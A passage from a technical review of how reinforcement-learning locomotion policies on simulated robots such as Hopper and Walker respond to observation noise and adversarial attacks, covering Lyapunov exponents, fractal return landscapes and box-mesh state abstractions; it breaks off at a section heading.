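Because the robot's policy stays fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the worst observation errors. The adversary can run the policy without access to its weights or gradients. A perfect solution would give the true worst case, but a trained network only approximates it.

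In PA-AD, a later method that Chen and colleagues used in their 2026 tests, a learned "director" chooses a harmful target action, and an optimiser finds a false observation that makes the policy take it. On HalfCheetah, the director chooses among combinations of six torques, which is easier than choosing among errors in 17 observation values.

Attacks can also do harm without running at every step. Young and Pugeault review earlier work in which performance fell even though attackers interfered only when the policy's predicted return was high or the gap between the best and worst action was large.

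### Returns of ordinary PPO policies under attack

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. Each row uses one limit ε, in normalised units, for both random and chosen errors.

| Study | Task | ε | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 | 2915 | 734 |
| | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4620 | 4480 | 914 |
| | Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 | 5648 | 884 |
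| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 636 |
| | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 |
| | Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |
| | HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |

The strongest attack removed at least three-quarters of the return in every row. A hopper that stood still for a full episode would collect about 1000, so returns of 734 and 636 mean the robot fell or moved backwards. Humanoid's bonus for staying up is 5 per step in this version, so a return of 884 suggests a fall within about the first 180 of the 1000 steps.

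On Ant and HalfCheetah, the learned adversary made the robots run the wrong way, so their returns were negative. The older robust Sarsa attack had mostly made them stop, leaving returns of 268 and 489. Testing only with that attack would have underestimated the damage. A stronger search could in principle find worse errors, so every figure in the last column is an upper limit on the true worst-case return.

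Random noise had much less effect, but the size of that effect is less certain than the table suggests. The two Hopper rows have almost the same noise-free return and the same ε, yet random noise reduced the return by 8 per cent in 2020 and 34 per cent in 2021. With 50 episodes in each test, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 800 between the noisy returns, so the policies or the noise procedures must have differed. The apparent gain on Humanoid probably reflects the greater variation in its noise-free returns, which had a standard deviation of 1074, compared with 87 under noise. A few early falls could have lowered the noise-free average.

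Other algorithms show the same weakness. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues trained 11 DDPG policies per task and reported the one with the median return under attack. The strongest attack cut that policy's return from 3302 to 606 on Hopper and from 1487 to 142 on Ant (ε = 0.2). On a pole-balancing task (ε = 0.3), a policy that had scored a perfect 1000 in every episode dropped to 92.

### Random and chosen errors at the same size

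More recently, Chen and colleagues measured how the difference between random and chosen errors changes as the limit, ε, grows. They trained PPO policies on HalfCheetah with four random seeds and tested them at four values of ε. Their returns are discounted with γ = 0.99, so they are much smaller than the totals above. Without noise, the average return was 422.

| ε | Random | Gradient on PPO's estimate | Maximal action difference | PA-AD |
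|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 415 | 405 | 337 | 338 |
| 0.10 | 383 | 367 | 225 | 168 |
| 0.15 | 368 | 332 | 162 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 322 | 281 | 117 | 22 |

At ε = 0.05, random noise reduced the return by less than 2 per cent, while the worst attack reduced it by 20 per cent. At ε = 0.20, random noise reduced it by 24 per cent and the worst attack by 95 per cent. The worst loss was 13 times the random loss at the smallest noise limit and 4 times at the largest, partly because the worst attack had already removed nearly all the return.

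Some of this difference comes from the number of inputs, as in the earlier calculation for linear policies. With equal weights and uniform random errors between −ε and ε, the worst change in a torque is √(3n) times the typical change, where n is the number of observation values. This ratio is about 7 for HalfCheetah, which has 17 values, and about 34 for the Humanoid task of 2020, which has 376. That may be one reason why random noise had little effect on performance in Humanoid, while attacks made it collapse.

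Time adds to the difference, because an attacker can also push the robot the same way for many steps in a row.

On the other tasks in the 2026 tests, losses grew faster than the limit. When ε doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the largest loss of discounted return from any of the four attacks rose from 52 to 162 on Hopper, from 50 to 139 on Walker2d and from 85 to 254 on HalfCheetah. The loss on Hopper then rose more slowly, to 169 at ε = 0.15 and 199 at ε = 0.20, because a robot that has already fallen cannot lose much more.

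### Differences between sensors

The gaps between sensors that Chen and colleagues found on Hopper depend on the size of the offset. An offset of 0.1 in a single reading never cost more than 8 per cent of the return. At 0.4 the results spread widely:

| Reading with an offset of 0.4 | Return (3548 without error) |
|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3584 |
| Leg joint angle | 3098 |
| Thigh joint angle | 2173 |
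| Height | 1094 |
| Vertical velocity | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 415 |

The most important sensor also changes with the size of the error. Disturbing the height reading did the most damage at 0.2 and 0.3, but at 0.4 disturbing the torso's angular velocity did more. A ranking of sensors at one noise level may therefore be wrong at another.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their separate limits for each sensor and state keep the loss of discounted return below a chosen tolerance. The largest loss from the four attacks stayed within the tolerance in 77 per cent of 48 test settings. For ordinary PPO with a tolerance of 40, the loss was 34 on HalfCheetah but 106 on Walker2d.

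A policy can fail seriously even when the limit holds, because discounting gives later rewards very little weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps into the episode is weighted at about 5 per cent. On Hopper with a tolerance of 40, no attack reduced the PPO policy's discounted return by more than 21. But over whole episodes, PA-AD cut the undiscounted total from 3472 to 2490. Discounted figures are therefore likely to understate how often a robot falls late in an episode.

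### Policies that tolerate sizeable errors

Reacher is the clearest case of tolerance to random noise, partly because the arm cannot fall over. One bad torque does not end the episode, and the policy can correct the arm's position at the next step. The policy also performed poorly without noise, so its score had less room to fall. It scored −11.4, whereas a DDPG policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reacher in 2020 scored −4.4. The tolerance did not extend to errors chosen by an attacker, since an attack with ε = 1.5 lowered the DDPG policy's return to −27.9.

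More surprisingly, the Hopper policy earned its usual return when its torso angle reading was offset by 0.4. The episode ends if the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians, so if the offset is also in radians, the false reading was always beyond that limit. The policy may rely on the torso's angular velocity instead, which would fit the large loss in return when that reading was wrong. The offset test does not establish whether it does, because it disturbs only one reading at a time.

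Memory alone did not help policies tolerate noise on MuJoCo tasks, though the grid example suggests it might. Zhang and colleagues gave PPO a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier observations, and otherwise trained it as usual. The strongest attack cut its return from 5696 to −513 on Ant and from 5609 to −886 on HalfCheetah, similar to the results for policies without memory. Training on only accurate observations does not reward a network for checking one observation against another.

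How a policy is trained makes a larger difference. At ε = 0.20 on HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO's score fell from 422 to 22, while the score of a policy that Chen and colleagues trained with a penalty on changes in its actions fell only from 349 to 338. Both policies controlled the same body on the same task, so the collapse of ordinary policies can be avoided on this robot.

### Changes in the action

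The robot evaluations above report returns, which do not show how much the torques changed. For Atari video games, where an action is one of a few joystick moves, the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the share of actions that provably stay the same whatever the attacker does within the limit. That share was zero for ordinary agents on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. The method could not rule out a change in any of their actions, though some might still have stayed the same.

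The maximal action difference attack offers indirect evidence that the damage to a robot policy does not depend only on how much its torques change. The attack searches for the observation noise that changes the torques most, relative to the policy's own randomness. On Humanoid it was nearly the most harmful attack, cutting the return from 5271 to 1140. On Walker2d it cut the return only from 4620 to 4469, about the same as random noise, while the robust Sarsa attack cut it to 914 within the same limit. Unless the search failed, the robust Sarsa attack did more damage while changing the torques less. The Walker2d policy could evidently absorb large changes in its torques as long as they did not push the robot towards a fall.

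## Why does a small error grow, and where does the sensitivity come from?

A small error grows when the policy and the body together magnify it faster than they correct it. Researchers have measured this growth in most of the walking and running policies they tested, including some with nearly perfect scores. The cause is less clear. It doesn't seem to be neural networks alone, because linear policies are fragile too, and two networks that control the same robot can differ greatly in sensitivity.

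### How one false reading spreads

Let δₜ be the sensor error at step t, and let dₜ be the gap between the robot's state and the state it would have reached with accurate readings. While both are small,

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (A + BJ) dₜ + BJ δₜ

A describes how the body carries a displacement forward if the torques stay the same. B describes how the body responds to a change in torque, and J, the policy's Jacobian, describes how the torques respond to a change in the observation. A sensor error can move the body only by changing the torques, so it enters only through BJ. After that, the displacement grows or shrinks according to A + BJ, even if every later reading is correct.

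For the one-input controller from the section on measurement, A + BJ is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 near upright, so it recovers quickly from a false reading. If the policy ignored its input, BJ would be zero and sensor errors would have no effect, but any existing lean would grow. If the policy were three times as steep, A + BJ would be −1.3 and the robot would overcorrect, so the gap would switch sides and grow by 30 per cent at each step.

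For a walking robot, A, B and J change from step to step as the feet land and the joints move. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ₁ measures their combined effect. On average, the gap grows by a factor of e^λ₁ per step.

### Exponents of trained policies

In 2024 Young and Pugeault estimated exponents for the SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 policies from their noise test. They added a seventh task, Pointmass, in which the policy moves a point to a fixed place on a plane.

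SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on Pointmass and the two Cartpole tasks, so small displacements died out. On the three Walker tasks and Cheetah Run, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all had positive exponents and met the paper's criterion for chaos. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on the simple tasks. The cartpole it controlled kept circling within a high-scoring region instead of settling at one point.

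The table gives the values for ordinary Dreamer V3, averaged over seeds. The last column is the time a gap of 0.0001 would take to reach 1 if it kept growing at the average rate.

| Task | Return (maximum 1000) | Exponent per step | Steps from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | 283 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 370 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 618 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 55 |
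| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 57 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 68 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 273 |

In Walker Walk, an initial gap of 0.0001 that grows as e^(0.161t) reaches 1 after ln(10,000) / 0.161 ≈ 57 of the episode's 1000 steps. More accurate sensors would delay the divergence only slightly, because each tenfold cut in the initial gap adds ln(10) / 0.161 ≈ 14 steps.

The paper's table gives no unit for the rate, but the definition divides by the number of environment steps, which suggests the rate is per step. Another result supports this. When Young and Pugeault tilted the torso of a SAC-controlled Walker by 0.0005 degrees (about 0.000009 radians), the motion diverged clearly after 50 steps. Over 50 steps, a rate of 0.161 per step would magnify the tilt about 3000 times, while the same rate per ten steps would only about double it.

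### Chaotic motion with a high return

Walker Stand has the highest exponent in the table and one of the highest returns. The policy keeps the robot upright almost perfectly, yet two copies that start 0.0001 apart soon move differently.

These results are compatible because chaotic motion stays within a limited region, and many of the differences within that region don't affect the reward. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault note that the standard reward for Humanoid Walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. Many different movements of the arms and legs can therefore earn the same score.

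Young and Pugeault also estimated an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative on Pointmass and Cartpole, even for Dreamer V3, whose states diverged there. On Walker and Cheetah it was positive, so the reward at a given step became unpredictable. Unpredictable rewards need not lower the total return, because high and low rewards can average out over an episode. But when Young and Pugeault shifted the starting state of a SAC-controlled Walker in one direction by varying amounts, the total return rose and fell abruptly, and some starting states led to returns far below the policy's usual level.

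### Is the neural network to blame?

The 2024 paper also includes a controller that applies no torque. Its exponent was zero on every task, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the neural controllers directly influence stability.

The comparison with zero torque is weak for a running robot, because a Walker without torque collapses and comes to rest, while a trained one moves throughout the episode. The comparison therefore changes both the controller and the motion. A fairer test would use a linear or hand-designed controller that walks at the same speed, but neither paper includes one.

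Some comparisons in *GIFT* are closer, because a network controls the robot in every case:

| Task | SAC return | SAC exponent | PPO return | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 976 | 0.066 | 961 | 0.046 |
| Walker Run | 759 | 0.084 | 656 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 | 0.065 | 84 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid Walk | 920 | 0.192 | 28 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 | 0.206 | 12 | 0.010 |

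On Humanoid, SAC's exponents are 6 to 21 times as high as PPO's. PPO's returns are so low that its robots probably spent most of the time on the ground. So a neural network in the control loop doesn't by itself produce a large exponent, and a low exponent can mean that the robot has failed.

The robot's body isn't enough to cause the sensitivity either. Further training the SAC policies towards a single reference motion greatly lowered their exponents and mostly preserved their returns, as the section on reducing sensitivity describes, so the same robots can walk under a neural network with much less divergence. The sensitivity more likely comes from the particular way of moving that ordinary training finds.

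Young and Pugeault attribute this to the reward. They argue that a policy learns to control only the parts of the state that the reward constrains, and that the rest can become chaotic. This fits SAC and TD3, which were stable on the tasks that reward staying in a fixed place, but not Dreamer V3, which had a positive exponent on those same tasks. The lack of constraint also explains only why an error need not die out, and something else has to make it grow. For example, if the reward ignores where a robot is in its stride, two copies could walk with the same gait a moment apart, and the distance between them would stay roughly constant.

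### Fractal return landscapes

Chaos also affects how the return depends on the policy's parameters, such as its network weights. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) worked out when a tiny change to the parameters is certain to have only a tiny effect on the discounted return.

Suppose the parameters change by a small amount δ. The old and new motions separate roughly as δe^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, while a reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ. There are two cases:

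- If λ < −ln γ, discounting shrinks the rewards faster than the gap grows. The return then changes at most in proportion to δ.
- If λ > −ln γ, the gap grows faster. After about T = ln(1/δ) / λ steps the two motions are unrelated, and discounting has reduced the remaining rewards only by a factor of γ^T = δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ.

In the second case α is below 1, and the best general guarantee is

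change in return ≤ K δ^α

for some constant K. A curve that needs such a bound can be fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however far we zoom in. It may have no slope for a training algorithm to follow.

At the usual γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step, and all seven Dreamer V3 exponents given above exceed it. For Walker Walk, α is about 0.06, so shrinking the parameter change by a factor of 1000 lowers the guaranteed bound by a factor of only 1.5. The theorem applies equally to small changes in the starting state, which is consistent with the jumps in return that Young and Pugeault found on Walker.

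This is a worst-case bound, so the landscape can be jagged when the exponent is above the threshold, but it doesn't have to be. If the reward is constant, for example, the landscape is flat no matter how chaotic the motion is. The theorem also assumes an infinitely long episode. Wang and colleagues note that with a finite number of steps and differentiable physics, the return is always smooth, though it can still be extremely steep.

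They tested the idea by moving a policy's parameters along a line in tiny steps and plotting the return, using a reward based on Hopper's height. The plot was almost straight at γ = 0.8, rough at 0.9, and looked completely jagged at 0.99. However, the policy was untrained, with random weights drawn at a standard deviation of 10. Weights that large push most of the network's tanh units to their limits and make its output unusually abrupt, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained hoppers.

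Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain that training can work on such rough landscapes because random actions smooth the objective. A training algorithm that samples each action from a Gaussian works with an average over nearby actions, which varies more gently than the return of any single policy. They show that this average follows the heat equation, with the variance of the actions in place of time. A larger variance therefore removes more of the fine detail, just as heat flow evens out sharp temperature differences over time.

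Too much variance also erases a narrow optimum, while too little leaves the landscape jagged. Both extremes failed on a task where a hopper had to stand. Users normally run the finished policy without random actions, so its return is no longer smoothed this way.

### Trained policies on the edge of failure

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence about trained policies. For each of PPO, TD3 and SAC, they saved 200 policies at different stages of training. They made 1000 copies of each policy, updated each copy with a single training step computed from different data, and ran it for up to 1000 simulation steps from the same starting state. Most experiments used Brax, a physics simulator other than MuJoCo, but some used the Control Suite.

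Policies with the same average return after an update could differ widely in how much that return varied. For some policies, up to about 10 per cent of updates produced a return less than half the most common value. In one Hopper comparison, the policy with the more variable return had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed, while the policy with the steadier return stayed upright and could be slower.

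The failures were usually sudden. Successful and failing versions of a policy collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. In Walker2d the misstep ended the episode, while in HalfCheetah the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

Rahn and colleagues then trained new networks to imitate the TD3 policies. On average, the imitators failed after an update about as often as the originals. Imitation is ordinary supervised learning, so this suggests that the fragility comes at least partly from the gait and not only from reinforcement learning updates. But the correlation between the failure rates of individual imitators and their originals varied, from 0.98 on HalfCheetah to only 0.22 on Walker2d.

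These experiments changed the policy's weights and left its observations accurate. A weight change alters the torques slightly in almost every state, so it resembles a persistent action error more than sensor noise. A gait that fails after such a small change probably has little margin for sensor errors either, but the study did not test this.

### Training on accurate observations

The standard tasks give the policy accurate observations throughout training. This removes the term BJδ from the equation for the gap, so sensor errors never affect the return during training. The return can still fall if the policy handles real displacements badly, which depends on A + BJ.

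Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, point out that in a fully deterministic environment the best policy can reduce to one trajectory from start to goal. In this extreme case, a fixed list of torques would score as well as a policy that reacts to what it observes. Any slopes J would give the same return, as long as the policy gave the right torques along that trajectory.

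Actual training is less extreme, because random actions and small starting offsets push the robot off its path, so it has to recover. Even so, the policy can safely react very strongly to tiny differences between observations, because in training those differences always reflect real differences in the robot's state. The direct test of this cause is to train otherwise identical policies with and without observation noise, which the section on reducing sensitivity covers.

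### Narrow starting states

A related explanation is that the policy learns to act well only near the path it usually follows. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) call such policies "trajectory-centric" and attribute them to the narrow starting states and termination rules of the Gym tasks.

One study trained two simple kinds of policy. One was linear, and the other applied a linear map to sines of random combinations of the observations. The linear policies scored 3651 on Hopper and 6440 on Humanoid, compared with published scores of 3668 and 6482 for neural networks. The study's walker walked well from an upright start, but small disturbances could make it fall and it could not get up again, so a policy can be fragile without being a deep network.

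Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the role of the starting states by comparing three versions of the Hopper and Walker tasks. The first used a narrow range of starts and ended the episode after a fall. The second kept those starts but let the episode continue. The third also let it continue but used varied starts, some with the robot lying down. The researchers then pushed the trained robots for half a second and measured how far the robots travelled. Policies trained from varied starts coped best, although none of the robots had been pushed in training.

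That is good evidence that narrow starts make robots vulnerable to pushes, but weaker evidence about sensor noise, because a push perturbs the robot's state rather than its observations. Narrow starts also can't explain all of the chaotic motion. The Control Suite starts its Walker in random poses, and the policies that Young and Pugeault trained there still had positive Lyapunov exponents.

### Torques at their limits

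A policy may use each motor almost like a switch, at full torque in one direction or the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, by Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), applies it to continuous control with Bernoulli policies, which choose between two values for each action.

The usual rewards encourage such behaviour because they charge so little for torque. On Hopper, full torque at all three joints costs only 0.003 per step, while moving forward at 2.8 m/s earns 2.8. Suppose that an extra unit of torque a at one joint would raise the future return by m, and that this effect is linear. The best torque then maximises

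m a − 0.001 a²

and the answer is a = 500m, cut off at −1 and 1. The torque swings from one limit to the other as m goes from −0.002 to 0.002. If m changes sign with the robot's posture, the ideal policy is very steep at that point.

Reducing observation noise helps a policy that acts like a switch less than it helps a smooth one. Suppose a policy outputs a torque of 1 when its input s is positive and −1 when s is negative, and an error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is added to s. The error can change the output only if s is within ε of zero, and when it does, the torque jumps by 2. If p is the probability density of s near zero, the average squared change in torque is 2pε. For a smooth policy, it is proportional to ε². Making the error 100 times smaller therefore cuts the average squared change by a factor of 10,000 for the smooth policy but only 100 for the switch.

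A small error has no effect away from the switching point, however. Whether bang-bang control makes a robot more sensitive overall depends on how often it is close to switching and whether a brief torque in the wrong direction matters at that moment. None of the tests in the previous section counted how often torques flipped, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Linear regions in the network

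Many policies are ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of observations into regions and acts as a different linear policy in each one. If training packed many small regions around the robot's usual path, quite different linear policies could apply to nearby observations.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this happens. They trained PPO policies on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer, using 18 network shapes and five random seeds. For each policy, they joined successive observations from an episode with straight lines and counted how often the path crossed from one region to another. To compare networks, they divided the count by the number of neurons and the path length.

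On HalfCheetah, this density rose by about 50 per cent during training when they measured it along a fixed path recorded from the finished policy. It fell when they measured it along the path the policy followed at each stage, because that path grew longer faster than the number of crossings increased. Paths from random actions had similar densities, so the network had not developed an especially intricate structure around its own gait.

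Cohan and colleagues conclude that a growing number of regions is not the main source of these policies' complexity. The number of regions is also only loosely related to sensitivity. A crossing between neighbouring regions with slopes of 1.00 and 1.01 makes almost no difference to the action, while noise within a single region with a slope of 100 would change the action a lot. A linear policy has only one region, yet the linear walkers described above were still fragile.

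### Contact with the ground

Contact can magnify a small error because it changes the forces on the body abruptly. Suppose two copies of a robot each have a foot descending at 1 m/s, but one foot is 1 mm higher. The higher foot lands a millisecond later, and during that millisecond the ground pushes only on the other robot. The two therefore leave the contact with different velocities as well as different positions. MuJoCo's soft contacts spread the force over a short time but do not remove this effect.

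The 2024 exponents fit this explanation but don't establish it. SAC and TD3 were stable on the tasks without feet and chaotic on those with feet, but those tasks also differ in the number of joints and in what they reward. Other results show that contact is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large exponent. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on Cartpole, which has no ground contact, and Wang and colleagues found a jagged return landscape for an untrained policy on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that touches nothing. In *GIFT*, a PPO policy kept Walker standing, which requires ground contact, with a return of 959 and an exponent of only 0.008.

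Rajeswaran and colleagues list contact discontinuities among the features that make the Gym robots difficult, but they did not vary them. A direct test would keep the robot and policy fixed, vary the floor's stiffness, and measure the exponent at each setting. This would isolate the effect of contact, which comparisons between tasks cannot do.

### Does further training increase the sensitivity?

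The evidence on this question is indirect. The 50 per cent rise in region density along a fixed path would suggest a modest increase in sensitivity, but region density does not measure how strongly the action changes. Zhao and colleagues found a link between high training returns and poor results under noise, but they compared different variants of PPO, not one policy at successive stages of training.

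The 2024 work by Wang and colleagues suggests one way later training could become more delicate. Randomness in a policy's actions smooths the objective, and the algorithm often reduces that randomness as the policy improves. The return then becomes more sensitive to changes in the parameters, but this doesn't show that the policy itself reacts more strongly to its observations.

Rahn and colleagues found that a single TD3 run can produce both fragile and steady policies with similar returns. When they interpolated linearly between the weights of a fragile policy and a steady one, the return usually stayed high throughout, so a fragile policy could become steadier without first getting worse. Ordinary training did not reliably follow this path. When they rejected updates that worsened the lowest returns, the policies became less likely to fail within 40 updates.

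None of these studies tracked one policy's Jacobian or Lyapunov exponent through training, so it is still unknown whether sensitivity normally rises. Measuring both at regular checkpoints, along the same set of states, would show whether the policy has become steeper or the robot has only begun to move faster.

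## Why is it hard to replace the robot's states with a small set of categories?

A policy that acts on a category instead of an exact state acts on a slightly wrong observation, because the category doesn't specify which of its states the robot is in. The number of categories needed therefore depends on how much error the policy can tolerate, and on how many different states the robot visits. For ordinary Hopper policies, Gillen and Byl counted an average of about 3,000 boxes for the states at the top of each hop alone, although each policy is a matrix of only 33 numbers.

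### From box width to observation noise

The simplest state abstraction is a grid that divides every observation value into equal boxes of width d. Suppose that the policy receives only the centre of the box that contains the robot's state. A reading x then reaches the policy as x + δ, where δ lies between −d/2 and d/2. If readings fall evenly across a box,

average of δ² = (1/d) ∫ δ² dδ, from −d/2 to d/2, = d²/12

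If a state variable is grouped into intervals of width d, and the policy receives each interval's midpoint instead of the true value, the error has a standard deviation of d/√12 ≈ 0.29d when the true values are spread evenly within each interval. The physics continues from the true state, so grouping changes only the policy's input, as observation noise does.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a policy tolerates noise with standard deviation σ on every reading, it should tolerate boxes about σ/0.29 ≈ 3.5σ wide. For σ = 0.1 in normalised units, the boxes would be about 0.35 wide, so a reading that ranges from −3 to 3 would need about 17 of them.

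The attack tests of Zhang and colleagues suggest how much return a policy might lose with such boxes. For Hopper, they limited the error in each normalised reading to 0.075, which is the largest error that a box of width 0.15 can cause. Within that limit, random errors reduced an ordinary PPO policy's return far less than chosen ones did. An adversary with the same limit could choose the errors that the boxes produce, so the boxes cannot reduce the return more than the worst possible attack would. But these tests don't show how much smaller the loss from the boxes would be.

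### How box errors differ from random noise

Random noise changes at every step, whereas a box error depends entirely on where the state lies in its box. The one-input controller from the section on measurement illustrates the difference. With accurate readings, it brings the robot's lean s to zero. With boxes of width 0.1, centred on 0, 0.1, −0.1 and so on, it behaves differently:

1. While the lean is between −0.05 and 0.05, the controller receives a reading of 0 and applies no torque. The lean grows by 10 per cent per step.
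2. Once the lean passes 0.05, the reading jumps to 0.1. The controller applies a torque of 0.66, which pushes the lean back to about −0.01.
3. The lean then grows in the other direction for about 20 steps, until it passes −0.05 and the controller pushes it back again.

The robot rocks from side to side indefinitely, with a root-mean-square lean of about 0.028. Independent random errors with the matching standard deviation of 0.029 would produce a lean of about 0.024. The 0.29d rule therefore predicts the size of the disturbance roughly correctly here, but it doesn't predict the slow rocking. A box error that keeps the same sign for many steps acts more like a sensor's calibration error than like electrical noise, and its effects don't average out.

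Merging states can also hide information that the right action depends on. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, give the example of a two-legged NAO robot described only by its position and velocity on the floor. A stable robot and one that has become unsteady after a sharp turn can have the same four values, yet they need different actions. Where the robot goes next then depends on its earlier categories as well as its current one, so the simplified system is no longer Markov. Deng and colleagues therefore give the policy a history of categories and actions. A history could also help with boxes, since the order in which a robot passes through them gives some information about where it is inside the current one.

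### Equal boxes and boxes fitted to the action

For example, suppose a policy has one input, s, between −1 and 1, and its action is a = tanh(8s). If any two states in a box must have actions within 0.1 of each other, equal boxes can be no wider than 0.1/8 = 0.0125, because the slope is at most 8. Covering the range then takes 2/0.0125 = 160 boxes.

Most of these boxes are unnecessary. When s is above 0.184, the action stays between 0.9 and 1, so one box could cover everything from there to s = 1. Another could cover the matching negative range. With equal-sized boxes, about 130 of the 160 fall in these two ranges. If we instead divide the action into steps of 0.1 and group all the states that lead to the same step into one box, 20 boxes are enough.

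Making the controller ten times steeper raises the number of equal boxes to 1,600, but the number of fitted boxes stays at 20. A controller that only switches between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other needs just two fitted boxes. A steep policy therefore needs many boxes in a uniform grid, but it doesn't necessarily need many categories. Steepness makes some fitted boxes extremely narrow, so a tiny sensor error can put the robot in the wrong one.

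*Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) describes a way to learn categories based on the actions a trained policy takes. The method gives each state a probability of belonging to each category, then adjusts the categories to make the policy's own trajectories as likely as possible. States that receive similar actions tend to end up in the same category.

The gap between the two kinds of box becomes very large with several sensors. Across a box of width d, one torque of a linear policy varies by d times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If that sum is 1 for each of Hopper's torques, a tolerance of 0.1 requires boxes 0.1 wide. Covering a range of −3 to 3 then takes 60 boxes per sensor, or 60¹¹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ boxes for all 11 sensors. By comparison, there are at most 8,000 fitted categories, the figure from the first section.

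However, the obvious way to find which fitted category a state belongs to is to run the original policy and see what torques it produces, and then the categories haven't replaced anything. Fitted categories also ignore the later motion, as the first section explained. A uniform grid avoids the first problem because rounding each reading identifies the state's box.

### Counting only the states the robot visits

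Abel asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster. Smaller boxes help preserve near-optimal behaviour but make the other two requirements harder to meet. Dividing the range of each of Hopper's 11 sensors into 17 intervals gives a full grid of 17¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹³ boxes.

A hopping robot never enters most of them, because its joints move together in a limited number of ways. The mesh dimension D describes how the number of visited boxes N grows as they shrink:

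N ∝ (1/d)^D

Halving the box width doubles the number of boxes needed to cover a line (dimension D = 1) and quadruples the number needed to cover a flat surface (D = 2). For a hopper subjected to pushes, Gillen and Byl measured D = 3.83. A set of that dimension spanning all 17 boxes in each direction would occupy about 17^3.83 ≈ 5 × 10⁴ boxes, while the full grid has hundreds of millions of times as many.

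The usable box width is proportional to the tolerated noise σ, so the number of boxes grows as (1/σ)^D. A policy that tolerates half as much noise needs about 14 times as many boxes when D = 3.83, and 2,048 times as many when the robot's motion is complex enough to fill all 11 dimensions.

### Box meshing with a pushed hopper

Gillen and Byl built their meshes by exploring where pushes could send a trained robot:

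1. They let the robot hop steadily from 10 starting conditions and recorded its state at the highest point, or apex, of each hop.
2. They normalised each state and rounded every value to the nearest multiple of the box width. A lookup table stored only the boxes that the robot had reached.
3. From each stored state, they simulated one hop for each of 25 horizontal pushes. The pushes ranged from −15 to 15 newtons and lasted 0.01 seconds.
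4. If the next apex fell in a new box, they added that box and repeated step 3 from there. If the robot fell, they recorded a move to a single failure state.
5. They stopped when no push led to a new box.

The policies came from four kinds of training, with ten random seeds each. Some policies trained with slight Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01 on the torques and 0.001 on the observations). Some trained for 250 more rounds with a reward that favours a low mesh dimension, described below. The table gives the average number of boxes, with box widths measured in standard deviations of each observation value.

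| Training | Width 0.4 | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.9 | 129.0 | 289.2 | 2975.2 |
| With noise | 40.7 | 73.3 | 231.6 | 2133.3 |
| With modified reward | 26.0 | 41.8 | 67.7 | 684.4 |
| With both | 15.1 | 24.6 | 45.1 | 297.2 |

Making the boxes four times narrower increased the number of boxes in the ordinary mesh by a factor of 46. Training with noise reduced the number of boxes by 20 to 43 per cent, depending on the width, and the modified reward reduced it by 60 to 77 per cent. Using both reduced it by 90 per cent at the smallest width. Some of the modified reward's benefit could come from longer training, because no group received 250 extra rounds with the ordinary reward.

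At a width of 0.35, these counts imply around 100 boxes for an ordinary policy, far fewer than the estimate of 5 × 10⁴. The estimate assumes that the robot uses the full range of every sensor, but the apex states of a steady gait lie close together. The mesh also holds only one snapshot per hop, so a table that set the torques at every control step would need additional boxes for the rest of the hop.

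Gillen and Byl examined the policy with the smallest mesh from each of two groups, those trained with noise and those trained with both noise and the modified reward. They applied 100 random pushes of 5 to 15 newtons, in any direction in the vertical plane, and used narrower boxes. The reachable states had a dimension of 3.83 for the first policy and 3.16 for the second. Boxes ten times narrower would therefore make the first mesh about 6,800 times larger and the second about 1,400 times larger. For single trajectories, the dimensions were 1.38 and 1.16, close to 1, the dimension for a gait that repeats exactly. The comparison uses only one policy from each group, so the difference may not be typical.

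### How well the mesh predicts falls

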